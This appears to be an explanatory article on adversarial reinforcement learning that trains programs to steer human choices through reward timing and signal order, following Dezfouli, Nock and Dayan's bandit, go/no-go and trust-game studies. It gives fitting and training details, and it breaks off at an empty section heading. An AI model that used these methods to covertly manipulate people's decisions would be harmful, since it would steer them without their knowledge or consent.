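# Training an adversary to steer a learner's choices through its rewards and observations

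## How rewards and observations can steer a learner

People, animals and many computer programs learn by trial and error, repeating actions that led to good results. Anyone who controls what follows an action therefore has some influence over what the learner does next. Since the late 2010s, researchers have tried training programs to set a learner's rewards, or what it sees, so that it comes to favor actions chosen in advance. In the central experiments on people, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020, *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*) trained such programs for three laboratory tasks and then had volunteers play against them.

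The learner may be a person, a learning algorithm or a language model. The program that sets the learner's rewards or observations is called the adversary, a term from computer security that implies no ill will. Dezfouli and colleagues point out that the same method can be used for cooperation, and they built one adversary to produce an even split of money.

### The loop between learner and adversary

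The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, a family of methods for making a series of decisions where each one can affect the next. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes an agent that interacts with an environment in a repeating cycle. The agent takes an action, the environment returns a reward and an observation, and the agent updates its internal state. The reward is a number that scores how well things are going, and the observation is whatever else the agent gets to see, such as a picture on a screen. The agent's policy gives the probability of each action, given what has happened so far. The goal is to find the policy that collects the most reward over the whole run, which can mean passing up a reward now to get several later.

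*Reinforcement Learning: A Survey* (1996) explains that a reinforcement learning agent receives a reward for the action it took but is never told which action would have been best. By contrast, a program that learns to sort photographs usually gets the right answer for every photograph in its training set. The agent can find the best action only by trying the others, and each try gives it just one more outcome. Anyone who controls which outcomes follow which actions therefore has a good deal of influence over what the agent learns to choose.

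In an ordinary psychology experiment, the rewards follow a rule that the experimenter wrote beforehand. For example, the left button might give a reward 40% of the time and the right button 60%. Dezfouli and colleagues replaced the rule with an adversary that tries to steer the person's choices. On each trial, the person receives the reward for their last action and a new observation, then acts again. Without the person seeing it, the adversary decides what reward each action will bring, what the person will observe next, or both.

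This setup has two kinds of reward. The learner reward is what the learner receives, such as a smiley face worth one cent. The adversarial reward is the score that the adversary is trained to maximise, such as one point each time the learner picks the target action, which the designers chose beforehand. The learner does not know about the adversarial reward.

The adversary is also a reinforcement learning agent, and its environment is the learner. Its actions are the rewards and observations it sends, which it chooses based on the learner's history if it has access to it. A reward on trial 10 may still affect the learner's choices on trial 30, so the adversary has to plan ahead like any other reinforcement learning agent.

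### A simple learner

How rewards affect choices depends on the learner. A standard model is Q-learning, which *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019) summarises for a choice between two options. The learner uses one rule to estimate each option's reward from experience and another to choose between them, more often picking the one with the higher estimate.

The learning rule keeps a value Q for each action. After the learner takes an action and receives reward r, the value of that action changes as follows:

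Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

The term in brackets is the prediction error, the difference between what came and what the learner expected. The learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far the value moves toward the latest outcome. (Q-learning in general also counts the value of the situation to which an action leads. Models of a simple two-choice task usually drop that part, and what remains is a rule that psychologists know as Rescorla–Wagner.)

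With α = 0.2 and a starting value of 0.5, a reward of 1 raises the action's value to 0.5 + 0.2 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. If the learner then picks the same action again and gets nothing, the value falls to 0.6 + 0.2 × (0 − 0.6) = 0.48. If the unrewarded try comes first, the value falls from 0.5 to 0.4, and the reward then raises it to 0.52. Both orders give one reward in two tries, but the final values differ because recent outcomes weigh more. Each further choice of the action shrinks the weight of every earlier outcome by a fifth.

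An action that the learner does not choose keeps its old value. *Modulation of value-based decision making behavior by subregions of the rat prefrontal cortex* fitted this kind of model to rats choosing between two holes, and explicitly left the value of the unchosen side unchanged. A reward assigned to one action therefore has no effect on the learner while it is choosing the other. If a few bad outcomes early on drive the learner away from an action, its low estimate of that action's value stays the same until it chooses the action again.

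The choice rule is usually the softmax, which turns values into probabilities. For two actions A and B it reads:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(Q_A − Q_B)))

*Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* (Wilson and Collins, 2019) describes softmax as a rule that mostly picks the most valuable option and occasionally picks a worse one, by mistake or to explore. The inverse temperature, β, sets how strictly the learner follows its values. At β = 0 the learner ignores them and chooses at random. Suppose a reward has just raised A's value to 0.6 while B's is still 0.5. The learner then picks A 62% of the time with β = 5 and 73% of the time with β = 10, so a single reward makes A the more likely choice but doesn't guarantee it.

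Real people may not follow these two rules. Wilson and Collins describe several alternatives, including a learner that repeats a choice that was just rewarded and switches after one that was not, and another that tends to repeat its recent choices regardless of reward. An adversary would need to steer each one differently. The first learner responds only to the last outcome, so a long run of early rewards would not help the adversary later. Early success in steering the second might last after the rewards have stopped.

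### The two-choice task and its reward budget

Most of this research uses a task called a two-armed bandit, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. Dan and Loewenstein published the version used here as an open competition, and Dezfouli and colleagues adopted it. The learner makes 100 choices between two options. Before each choice, the adversary assigns a reward to one option, both or neither. The learner then sees only the outcome of the option it chose.

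Without further rules, the task would be trivial. According to Thorndike's Law of Effect, an old principle of psychology, responses followed by satisfaction become more likely to recur. An adversary with unlimited rewards could therefore reward the target action every time and never reward the alternative. This would probably work, but we would learn nothing from it because the target action would simply be the better one.

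Hence there is a reward budget: each action must receive exactly 25 rewards over the 100 trials. Dan and Loewenstein compare the problem to running a seminar with a different guest lecturer each week. The organiser knows which lectures are interesting, but has only a limited number of them and must decide when to schedule them to keep attendance high all year.

Dezfouli and colleagues had the task enforce the quota of 25 rewards per action. Once an action has had its 25 rewards, the task allows no more. If the adversary holds rewards back until the number remaining for an action equals the number of trials left, the task assigns that action a reward on every remaining trial. The adversary therefore has to assign all 25 rewards even to the action it is steering the learner away from, and can choose only when to assign them.

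Even so, Dan and Loewenstein put the number of possible static schedules, which are fixed before the task starts, at about 6 × 10^46. A dynamic schedule, which depends on the learner's choices so far, allows even more options because it can delay an unwanted reward until the learner seems settled on the target action.

The measure of success is the bias, the percentage of trials on which the learner chooses the target action. A learner with no preference scores 50%. The budget divides the rewards evenly between the two sides, so a learner that chose the same side 100 times would collect 25 rewards, whichever side it was, and one that tossed a coin would collect 25 on average. Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025), discussing the same task in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, note that this even division makes it possible to study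 influences on choice beyond the objective payoffs. If a group of learners chooses the target side much more often than the other, the cause must be the timing of the rewards or a preference the learners already had for that side.

If a learner picks the target action 73% of the time and (unrealistically) stays at that rate, it will find about 18 of 25 rewards placed on the target and about 7 of 25 placed on the other action. An adversary that can tell when the learner is more likely to choose each action can widen this gap by timing the rewards accordingly. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues measure the effect with "observed expectancy", the number of rewards a person has won from an option divided by the number of times they chose it. Someone who won 20 rewards in 70 choices of one side and 3 in 30 choices of the other would estimate the reward rates at 29% and 10%, although both are really 25%.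 The person calculated correctly, but from a lopsided sample that their own choices helped create.

### Steering through what the learner sees, and through repayments

In the go/no-go task of Dezfouli and colleagues, the adversary controls the observations but not the rewards. A person completes 350 trials. On 90% of them a "go" signal appears, such as an orange circle, and the person should press the space bar. On the other 10% a "no-go" signal appears, such as a blue triangle, and the person should not press. The adversary tries to cause as many mistakes as possible, either presses on no-go trials or missed presses on go trials. It again has a budget of exactly 315 go trials and 35 no-go trials, so it can change only their order. Its success is measured by the number of errors instead of the bias, and compared with the results of people who see the same mix in random order.

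The trust game is closer to ordinary dealings between people. An investor and a trustee play ten rounds. The investor starts each round with 20 units of money and may send any part of it to the trustee. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the trustee then chooses how much of the tripled sum to return. For example, if the investor sends 10 units, the trustee receives 30. If the trustee returns half, the investor finishes the round with 25 units and the trustee with 15. If the trustee returns a third, both finish with 20.

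In the experiments, the person is the investor and the adversary is the trustee, which may return 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of what it receives. The adversary has no reward quota, but the investor's behavior limits it. An investor who gets nothing back can stop sending money, which leaves an adversary trained for its own gain with nothing to keep. Dezfouli and colleagues trained one adversary to maximize its earnings over the ten rounds and another to leave the two players with equal totals. The two adversaries had the same rules and available moves, and only the adversarial reward differed.

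### How this differs from fooling a classifier

Much of the research on adversarial machine learning is about altered inputs rather than steering a learner's choices. An attacker changes a photograph, perhaps too slightly for anyone to notice, and a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) gives it the wrong label. Security specialists call this evasion. SecurityWeek's coverage of a taxonomy of attacks from NIST, the US standards institute, mentions confusing lane markings as a way to attack a self-driving car.

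An attack of that kind succeeds or fails immediately, on a single input, and the system it targets need not be learning at the time. In the bandit task, no input is doctored. When the person sees a smiley face, they have in fact earned a cent. No single trial would look odd on inspection, because the adversary steers the learner through the order of a hundred ordinary outcomes and through which of those outcomes the learner never sees.

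For this reason, the evidence on altered images is a poor guide to how easily people can be steered. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023) found that such alterations affect how machines identify pictures far more than how people do. This gives little reason to expect people to show the same resistance to a sequence of rewards, all of which they can plainly see.

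Steering has more in common with poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data that a system learns from, but the fit is loose. NIST (2025) classifies attacks partly by the stage in a system's life at which they occur. A person playing the bandit task has no separate stages for training and use, because they learn from every outcome and their next choice already reflects it.

This difference also makes the adversary harder to build. An attacker with access to a classifier can test altered photographs on it until one works. But a person goes through the 100 trials only once and has learned from them by the end, and an adversary trained by reinforcement learning needs far more practice than any group of volunteers could give it. Dezfouli and colleagues therefore had the adversary practise on a recurrent neural network, which carries a memory from each trial to the next, after fitting the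 network to choices that other people had already made.

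## Fitting a model of the learner from its past choices

To choose the adversary for the bandit task, Dezfouli and colleagues tested 18 combinations of training settings at nine points during training, with 2,000 simulated sessions for each combination at each point. This required 324,000 sessions of 100 choices each, not counting those used for training. Volunteers received 40 cents each for taking part, so the same sessions with people would have cost about $130,000. The chosen adversary then played against 157 people.

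Dezfouli and colleagues fitted a network, which they call the learner model, to records of ordinary play so that it could stand in for people. For the bandit task, they used data that Dan and Loewenstein had already released, from 484 people playing static schedules. For the other two tasks they collected their own data, from 770 people who saw the go and no-go signals in random order and 232 investors who received random repayments. One fitted model can be used to train several adversaries. For example, the selfish and the fair trustee were both trained against the same model of an investor.

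### How the network predicts a choice

The learner model is a network whose internal state, a short list of numbers with one for each cell, summarizes the session so far. Before each choice, the network receives the learner's previous action, the reward that followed and the current observation. In the go/no-go task, the observation identifies which signal is showing, but it adds nothing in the bandit task because the screen shows the same two squares every time.

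The network combines these inputs with its old state to make a new one. Dezfouli and colleagues used a gated recurrent unit, a standard design that controls how much of the old state survives each step. Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, give its equations, which in slightly different notation are:

Reset gate: g = σ(W₁u + V₁x + b₁)

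Update gate: z = σ(W₂u + V₂x + b₂)

Candidate state: n = tanh(W₃u + b₃ + g ⊙ (V₃x + c))

New state: x′ = (1 − z) ⊙ n + z ⊙ x

The inputs are u and the old state is x. The W's and V's are tables of weights, and the b's and c are constants. Fitting the model means finding good values for these weights and constants. The function σ maps any number to between 0 and 1, tanh maps it to between −1 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry.

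The last equation is close to the Q-learning rule. Suppose a cell holds the value of an action, the candidate n is the reward just received, and z is always 0.8. An old value of 0.5 and a reward of 1 then give 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, the same as Q-learning with a learning rate of 0.2. The network is more flexible because z can change from trial to trial and differ between cells. One cell might record the last few rewards and another how often the learner has switched sides, without anyone specifying this in advance.

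A final layer turns the state into one score per action, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The softmax needs a fixed list of options, so for the trust game Dezfouli and colleagues grouped the possible investments into five ranges, from 0–4 units up to 17–20.

### Measuring the error

The fitting procedure compares each prediction with what the person did. The loss, which it tries to make as small as possible, is

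L = −Σ log π(action taken)

where π is the probability that the network gave to the action the person then chose, and the sum runs over every trial of every person.

Suppose a person makes three choices to which the network had assigned probabilities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 0.22, 0.51 and 1.20, for a total loss of 1.94. A model that always predicted 50% would have a loss of 3 × 0.69 = 2.08, so the network did slightly better. If it had given the third choice a probability of only 0.05, that choice would have contributed 3.00 and the total would have been 3.73. Because the loss penalises confident mistakes heavily, training to minimise it makes the network less likely to predict near-certainty when people are erratic.

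An optimiser then adjusts the weights in small steps, each lowering the loss slightly. Dezfouli and colleagues fitted one set of weights to all the participants in a task, so the network's predictions at the start of a session are the same for everyone. Its later predictions differ between people only because of what they do during the session.

### Choosing the size of the network

Dezfouli and colleagues used 10-fold cross-validation to choose the number of cells, because a network with too few misses real habits and one with too many can memorise chance patterns in the data. This method splits the data into ten parts, fits the network on nine and scores it on the tenth, then repeats until each part has been the test once. They tried 3, 5, 8 and 10 cells and used the same procedure to decide when to stop training. Then they fitted a network with the best settings to the whole dataset. The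 table combines the dataset sizes with the settings that Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan list in *Supplementary Information for Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*.

| Task | Learners in the data | Cells | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit, simulated Q-learners | 1,000 | 5 | 46,700 |
| Bandit, people | 484 | 10 | 1,100 |
| Go/no-go, people | 770 | 8 | 11,600 |
| Trust game, people | 232 | 3 | 700 |

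The trust game has only ten rounds, so the 232 investors made 2,320 decisions in total, which may be why the smallest network did best. For people in the bandit task, the best network was the largest one tried, so a bigger one might have predicted better still.

For the go/no-go task, Dezfouli and colleagues also kept only people who made fewer than 32 errors in 350 trials, both to fit the model and to test the adversary later. The model therefore describes fairly attentive players.

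### Models that researchers write by hand

A recurrent network with only ten cells needs 300 weights just to pass its old state to the new one. Q-learning needs only a learning rate and an inverse temperature, both of which are easy to interpret. It can also be fitted with much less data, but it leaves out some of what people do.

Ger, Nachmani and colleagues (2024), in *Harnessing the flexibility of neural networks to predict dynamic theoretical parameters*, measured this loss of accuracy in 101 people who had played a two-choice task, two thirds of whom had bipolar disorder or depression. A recurrent network fitted to people's choices predicted them better than Q-learning did, even though the Q-learning model had separate settings for each person and an extra term for repeating the last choice. As a compromise, Ger and colleagues trained a network on 2,000 simulated Q-learners whose learning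 rates and temperatures sometimes jumped during the task, then used it to estimate both parameters for real people on every trial. It predicted choices better than ordinary Q-learning but worse than the network fitted directly to people, so keeping the familiar parameters still reduced accuracy somewhat.

CATIE, another hand-built model, which Dan and Loewenstein used alongside Q-learning to design schedules, is named for its components: contingent average, trend, inertia and exploration. The most distinctive is the contingent average, in which the learner looks for earlier moments that resemble the present one and favors the option that was best rewarded right after them, rather than keeping one running value per option. Suppose the last three outcomes were a reward followed by two blanks. If the left button was usually rewarded after that sequence in the past, the learner tends to choose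 left, even if that button has done poorly overall. *The partial-reinforcement extinction effect and the contingent-sampling hypothesis* found that a related model fit best when it compared sequences of four outcomes.

The other three components are simpler. Trend-following makes the learner respond to payoffs that seem to be rising or falling, inertia makes it repeat its last choice, and exploration makes it try an option regardless of its past payoffs.

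One reason to look beyond running averages is a strange pattern that *Learning in settings with partial feedback and the wavy recency effect* (2017) found across many experiments. After a risky option paid off with a rare success, people were fairly likely to choose it again on the next trial. On the trial after that, their interest fell to its lowest point. It then climbed for about 15 trials before declining again. In Q-learning, a reward has its greatest effect straight away and further outcomes wear it down, so the model has no way to produce the delayed rise. An adversary that practised on Q-learners would misjudge when such a reward pays off. (Rewards in the bandit task come on a quarter of trials for each side, so they are less rare than the successes that produce the wave, and the effect there may be weaker.)

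The main weakness of CATIE, as of any hand-built model, is that it can include only the habits somebody has noticed. For example, Shani-Narkiss and colleagues suspect that models based only on reward learning miss people's attraction to regular patterns.

### Very small networks

Ji-An and colleagues used networks with only one to four cells, aiming for both accuracy and readability. They fitted these to the choices of individual monkeys, rats and mice in three kinds of learning task, and compared them with more than 30 hand-built models. The small networks predicted best in every dataset. They also predicted best when compared only with models that had the same number of changing quantities, which rules out a longer memory as the reason. Their advantage probably came from flexibility in how the memory changes. A network with one or two cells has 40 to 80 adjustable parameters, while the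 hand-built models have 2 to 10.

The state of a network with one cell is a single number, the current preference for one action over the other. For each combination of action and reward, a graph can show how far the preference will move from any starting point. Ji-An and colleagues used such graphs to find that learning rates varied with the animal's current preference, and that the tendency to repeat choices was stronger in some states than in others. Someone planning to steer a learner could use the same graphs to see when a reward would have the most effect.

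A network fitted to one animal needed between 500 and 3,000 trials to outperform the hand-built models, and with less data it did worse than they did. A person in the bandit task makes only 100 choices. To reduce the data needed, Ji-An and colleagues used distillation. They trained a large "teacher" network on everyone's choices, then trained a small "student" network for each individual to match the teacher's probabilities. Probabilities carry more information than the choices themselves, because a predicted 55% chance of choosing the left button also shows that the choice was nearly a toss-up. In the hardest of the animal tasks, distillation cut the trials needed per animal from 3,000 to 350.

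They also used this method to model thousands of people who had each completed 150 to 200 trials of more complicated tasks. Networks of 5 to 20 cells predicted people's choices best, but networks of two to four cells also predicted them better than hand-built models with the same number of changing quantities. Dezfouli and colleagues' networks were already small by this standard. The larger difference is that Dezfouli and colleagues fitted one network to the whole group rather than one to each person.

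Networks fitted to individuals can reveal differences that matter for steering. Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing attractor geometry in human decision making via low-dimensional RNNs*, fitted two-cell networks to 641 people choosing between two slot machines. In some people, outcomes from one machine changed that machine's value with almost no effect on the other's, much as in basic Q-learning. In others, a good outcome from one machine also lowered the value of the other. Many fell in between. For someone of the second type, every unrewarded try of the target action makes the alternative more attractive, even though they have learned nothing about it, so an adversary would have to be more careful about gaps between rewards than with a Q-learner.

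### A single model for many experiments

Centaur, by contrast, is a language model with 70 billion parameters that Marcel Binz and colleagues presented in 2025. They trained an existing model further on written transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, which covered more than 60,000 people and ten million choices. They reported that it predicted the choices of new participants better than specialised cognitive models in almost every experiment. Someone building an adversary could use it as a ready-made learner model for a task with little data of its own. However, nobody can read off its learning rule as they can with a one-cell network, and each simulated choice takes far more computing, which matters when an adversary needs hundreds of thousands of sessions.

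In 2025, Namazova and colleagues questioned whether Centaur can stand in for a participant, arguing that its simulated behavior departs systematically from people's even though its predictions are accurate. When Centaur predicts a choice, it is given the person's real choices up to that point, so an error on one trial does not carry over to the next. When it simulates a whole session, its own earlier choices become its history, and small errors can add up. An adversary is trained on simulated sessions, so it depends on accurate simulation, which is harder than predicting one choice at a time.

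### Outside the recorded data

A learner model has to predict how people will respond to an adversary, but it is fitted to data from people who never faced one. This mismatch between the situations a model is fitted on and those it is used in is called covariate shift. Even in ordinary play, the data include few of the possible histories. Each bandit trial can end in four ways (left or right, rewarded or not), so ten trials can unfold in 4¹⁰, or about a million, ways. The 484 recorded players show at most 484 of them. For the rest, the network's predictions depend on similar histories leading to similar choices.

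That assumption may work well for typical histories, but training can push an adversary to create untypical ones. The adversary earns its reward from the model's choices, so it benefits from any mistake that makes the model easier to steer than a person. Suppose the model wrongly predicts that people will keep choosing one side through 30 unrewarded trials. The adversary will learn to save the rewards it gives out for later, and its simulated results will look excellent, but real people may abandon that side during those trials.

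Cross-validation cannot detect this, since all ten parts of the data come from ordinary play. Dezfouli and colleagues acknowledge the problem and say they kept their networks small to avoid it. A small network is less prone to extreme predictions in unfamiliar situations, but it has no more information than a large one about what people do in them.

Dezfouli and colleagues also suggest a more direct remedy for researchers who want to find conditions that produce a chosen behavior. If the behavior fails to appear, the researchers can add the new results to the data, refit the learner model and try again. Each round would add data from the situations in which the last model was wrong. Dezfouli and colleagues conjecture that this process would often converge, but they did not test it.

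Offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of records, has the same difficulty, and its remedies could be used here. One is to keep the agent close to the choices that appear in the records. For the bandit task, this would mean barring reward sequences unlike any that the recorded players received. Another is to fit several models to the same data and reduce the agent's reward wherever their predictions disagree. The adversary could rely on five learner models that all put the chance of a target choice between 70% and 75%, but its reward would be reduced if their predictions ranged from 30% to 95%. Both remedies may cause an adversary to miss a strategy that would work on people but never came up in ordinary play. The second can also fail because several models can make the same wrong prediction.

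Dezfouli and colleagues did not apply these methods, but their results roughly indicate how far the model was off. In the bandit task, the adversary achieved a bias of 76.4% against the learner model and 70% against people. The researchers suggest that the two groups of volunteers may have differed, which is a plausible explanation, but covariate shift would produce the same gap. One could test between these explanations by scoring the model on new volunteers playing the ordinary task and on others facing the adversary. If the model did much worse only on those facing the adversary, covariate shift would be the more likely cause.

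### Good predictions can still mislead an adversary

A model can predict choices well without capturing how rewards affect them. Suppose a person repeats their last choice 95% of the time after a reward and 75% of the time after no reward. If a quarter of choices bring a reward, the person repeats 80% of their choices overall. A model that always predicts an 80% chance of a repeat, regardless of reward, has an average loss of 0.50 per choice, compared with 0.47 for a model that uses the true rule and 0.69 for random guessing. It therefore achieves 87% of the possible improvement over chance. But an adversary could learn nothing from this model, because rewards don't change its behavior.

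The repayments in the trust game were random, so a change in investment after a generous repayment is probably a response to it. In records of everyday life, generous partners may attract investors who were already trusting, and a model could mistake that for an effect of generosity. Even with random repayments, the model still needs to be tested under an adversary, because they rarely produce the sustained patterns that an adversary would choose.

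Ji-An et al., Ger et al. and Xiong et al. judged their models by how well the models predicted recorded choices. Dan and Loewenstein propose comparing models by how well they can be used to shape behavior instead. They point out that prediction scores usually cover a narrow range of conditions and that it is unclear how to adjust them for a model's complexity. Testing models by using them to shape behavior avoids both problems, although a poor result may also reflect a poor search for a reward schedule.

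Dezfouli and colleagues ran a small version of such a test by swapping their two bandit adversaries. The adversary trained against the model of human players achieved a bias of only 55.2% against Q-learners, and the one trained against Q-learners achieved 58.1% against the human model. Both had scored above 73% against the models they were trained on. The swap shows how much an adversary's strategy depends on the model used to train it. It cannot show which model is closer to human behavior, because no people took part.

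## Training the adversary against the fitted model

With a fitted learner model, steering becomes a standard planning problem called a Markov decision process. It has states, actions, rewards, and the probability of reaching each state after a given action in a given state. Its defining condition, the Markov property, is that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. Draughts has this property for practical purposes, since someone who takes over a game halfway through can plan from the board alone.

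In the setup of Dezfouli and colleagues, the adversary is the agent and the learner model is most of its environment. One trial of the bandit task runs as follows:

1. The adversary reads the state and assigns a reward to the target action, the other action, both or neither.
2. The task checks this assignment against the reward budget and overrides it if necessary.
3. The learner model gives a probability for each side, and a random draw with those probabilities decides its choice.
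4. The learner model receives the outcome for the side it chose, which changes its internal state.
5. The adversary earns one point if the choice was the target action.

In the go/no-go task, the adversary has two actions, showing a go or a no-go signal. In the trust game, it has five, one for each share of the money it can repay.

### What the adversary needs to know

After 50 trials, the history of a bandit session is a list of 50 choices and 50 outcomes. The adversary doesn't need the list, because the learner model computes its next choice from its internal state alone. If x stands for that state once the latest inputs are in, then

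P(next choice | whole history) = P(next choice | x)

*mini-psych-agent* (2026) gives the same equality for networks fitted to people's choices in a range of psychological tasks. Any two histories that leave the network in the same state lead to the same predictions from then on. This is true of the network by construction, but a person might remember a suspicious run of losses that has faded from the network's state, so it may not be true of them.

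The internal state contains no record of the budget, however. The learner model receives only the outcome of the action it chose, so a reward assigned to the other action doesn't affect x. Suppose two sessions reach trial 60 with identical choices and outcomes, but the adversary still has to assign 5 rewards to the nontarget action in one and 20 in the other. The learner model is in the same state in both, but the adversary's task is much harder in the second. Dezfouli and colleagues therefore gave the adversary the trial number and the number of rewards assigned to each action so far. They also supplied the learner model's current choice probabilities. The adversary could have computed these from x, but supplying them directly speeds up training.

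An adversary that faces a known algorithm may not need a fitted model. In *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020) trained an attacker against a Q-learning program. The attacker's state includes the program's table of values, its current situation, its action, the situation that follows and the reward it is due. The attacker then raises or lowers that reward by up to a fixed limit. An adversary that faces a person can't read such a table, so it has to use the internal state of a fitted network instead.

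Researchers can also use a small internal state to study what an adversary does. George, Iyer and colleagues used four-cell networks to analyse the bandit and go/no-go tasks in *Attractor Inversion*. They concluded that adversaries change the preferences toward which people drift over many trials, rather than pushing each choice separately.

### Why the learner model stays fixed

Dezfouli and colleagues froze the learner model's weights while training the adversary. If the weights had kept changing, the same assignment of rewards would have had different effects from one session to the next. *Red Teaming with Mind Reading* (2022), a paper on attacks against reinforcement learning agents, uses the same approach and explains that fixing one player's policy turns a two-player problem into a single-player one. The problem is then Markovian for the adversary.

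A learner model with frozen weights still adapts during a session because its internal state changes after every outcome. These changes stand in for a person's learning. The model begins every session in the same state, like a volunteer who has never seen the task, so it suits an experiment in which each volunteer plays once. People who play repeatedly may start to notice the pattern, and a model fitted to first-time players could not predict that.

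### The adversarial rewards

The adversarial reward defines what counts as success. Dezfouli and colleagues call their two trustees MAX and FAIR.

| Adversary | Adversarial reward | Training method |
|---|---|---|
| Bandit | 1 for each choice of the target action | Deep Q-learning |
| Go/no-go | 1 for each error | Advantage actor-critic |
| Trust game, MAX | 3 × investment − repayment, in every round | Deep Q-learning |
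| Trust game, FAIR | Minus the final gap between the players' earnings, in the last round only | Deep Q-learning |

The MAX reward is the money the trustee keeps. Any repayment lowers it immediately and can raise it only through later investments. Round 10 is the last, so the trustee does best to repay nothing then. In round 9, a repayment is worthwhile only if it raises the next investment by more than a third of what it costs, because the trustee will keep three units for every unit invested in round 10. If the investor has sent 10 units, returning 25% of the tripled sum costs the trustee 7.5 units, so the investor must send at least 2.5 units more in round 10 than it otherwise would for the trustee to break even. Earlier repayments can raise investments in more rounds.

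The FAIR adversary receives zero for nine rounds and then loses one point for every unit of difference between the investor's and trustee's total earnings. If the score had penalised the gap in every round, some penalties would have been unavoidable. An investor who sends less than 5 units keeps more than 15, which the trustee cannot match even by returning nothing. Because the score is calculated only at the end, the adversary can accept a gap early on and close it later. Suppose the investor sends 4 units and the trustee returns 75% of the tripled sum, so that the investor earns 25 units and the trustee 3. If this generosity leads the investor to send all 20 units in a later round, the trustee can return 25%, so that the investor earns 15 units and the trustee 45. The gap over both rounds is then 8 units, down from 22 after the first.

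A single final score gives little guidance during training, however, because it depends on all ten repayments and does not show which of them helped. Zhang, Ma and colleagues had a similar problem. Their attacker originally lost one point whenever the learner's values favored the wrong action, and nothing otherwise. They replaced this with a loss that changes gradually. For a learner with two options, it becomes

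loss = max(0, Q_other − Q_target + η)

where η is a small margin. Suppose Q_other is 0.5, Q_target is 0.3 and η is 0.1. With a learning rate of 0.2, a reward of 1 raises Q_target to 0.44. The learner still values the other action more, so the original loss stays at 1. But the new loss falls from 0.3 to 0.16, which shows that the reward was a step in the right direction.

### Deep Q-learning

Ordinary Q-learning keeps a table with one entry for each combination of state and action. A table won't work here because the learner model's internal state consists of several continuous variables. Deep Q-learning replaces the table with a neural network that estimates a value for every available action from the state. For the bandit adversary, this value is the expected number of target choices in the rest of the session if the adversary takes that action now and the best actions afterwards. The learner's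 own Q-values instead estimate the reward from choosing each side.

Training moves the estimate for the action just taken closer to

r + γ × (value of the best action in the next state)

where r is the adversarial reward just earned and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Models of people in two-choice tasks usually drop the second term, but an adversary can't do without it.

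For example, suppose a learner switches actions after two unrewarded choices in a row. Three trials remain, and the learner has just chosen the target action once without a reward. The adversary has one reward left for the target and none for the other action. The learner will choose the target on the next trial whether or not the adversary assigns the reward now, so r is 1 either way. If the adversary assigns it now, the learner also chooses the target on the last two trials, and with γ = 1 the value is 1 + 2 = 3. If it waits, the learner switches to the other action for the last two trials, so the value is 1 + 0 = 1, and the difference comes entirely from the second term.

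During training, the adversary plays simulated sessions and stores each step in a replay buffer as a state, the action taken, the adversarial reward and the next state. The training procedure repeatedly draws a random batch of stored steps and adjusts the network to fit them. Neighboring trials in a session are very similar, so drawing steps at random keeps the network from fitting one stretch of play at the expense of the rest.

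The adversary also has to try actions that look poor, in case its estimates are wrong. It takes a random action with a small probability ε, and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimate. At ε = 0.1, it picks at random on about 10 of the 100 trials in a session.

For the bandit task, Dezfouli and colleagues trained a network with two layers of 128 units and four outputs, one for each way of assigning rewards. They also list four outputs for the trust game, although the trustee has five possible repayments. This is probably a mistake carried over from the bandit task, and anyone rebuilding the adversary would need five outputs.

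### Choosing among trained adversaries

The performance of deep Q-learning depends on settings chosen before training. Dezfouli and colleagues tried all 18 combinations of two replay buffer sizes (200,000 and 400,000 steps), three values of ε (0.01, 0.1 and 0.2) and three learning rates (0.001, 0.0001 and 0.00001). They tested each combination at nine points in training, which gave 162 candidate adversaries for the bandit task, and chose the one with the highest average bias in simulation.

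For each trustee, Dezfouli and colleagues compared the same 18 combinations of buffer size, ε and learning rate at three points in training, with 15,000 simulated games each time. The best adversary against the model of people used the larger buffer, an ε of 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.0001. The best adversary against the model of Q-learners also used the larger buffer, but with an ε of 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.001.

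Chance probably had little effect on the choice of bandit adversary. If the bias had a standard deviation of 15 points across sessions, an average over 2,000 sessions would have a standard error of about a third of a point. But running more sessions would not average out errors in the learner model, and picking the adversary with the highest score favors whichever one best exploits those errors.

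### Advantage actor-critic

For the go/no-go task, which has 350 trials, Dezfouli and colleagues switched to a method called advantage actor-critic. It trains two networks. The policy network, or actor, gives the probability that the next signal will be go or no-go. The value network, or critic, estimates how many errors are still to come. After each trial, the method computes the advantage, which measures how much better things went than the critic expected:

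advantage = r + γ × V(next state) − V(current state)

Suppose the critic predicts 9.0 more errors, the adversary shows a no-go signal, and the learner model wrongly presses the key. If the critic then predicts 8.4 more errors, the advantage with γ = 1 is 1 + 8.4 − 9.0 = 0.4, so training makes a no-go signal more likely in that state. If the learner model had correctly not pressed the key, the advantage would have been 0 + 8.4 − 9.0 = −0.6, and training would have made the signal less likely.

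An actor can settle too early on a rule that seems to work. To prevent this, Dezfouli and colleagues added a bonus for entropy, which is higher when the two probabilities are closer to even. They tried weights of 0.01 and 0.5, and the smaller weight caused more errors in 1,500 simulated sessions.

### How the task enforces the budget

The task blocks any reward beyond an action's quota and forces those that the adversary has held back too long, so even an untrained adversary assigns exactly 25 rewards to each action. Training therefore only has to teach the adversary to anticipate the consequences of this budget. An adversary that never voluntarily rewards the nontarget action will reach trial 76 with 25 rewards left for that action and 25 trials to go. From then on, the task forces a reward onto the nontarget action on every trial, and a learner that tries it once will probably choose it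 again.

The go/no-go task has a similar rule for signals. An adversary that chose go signals whenever it could would show 315 of them in a row, followed by 35 no-go signals.

### A ten-trial example

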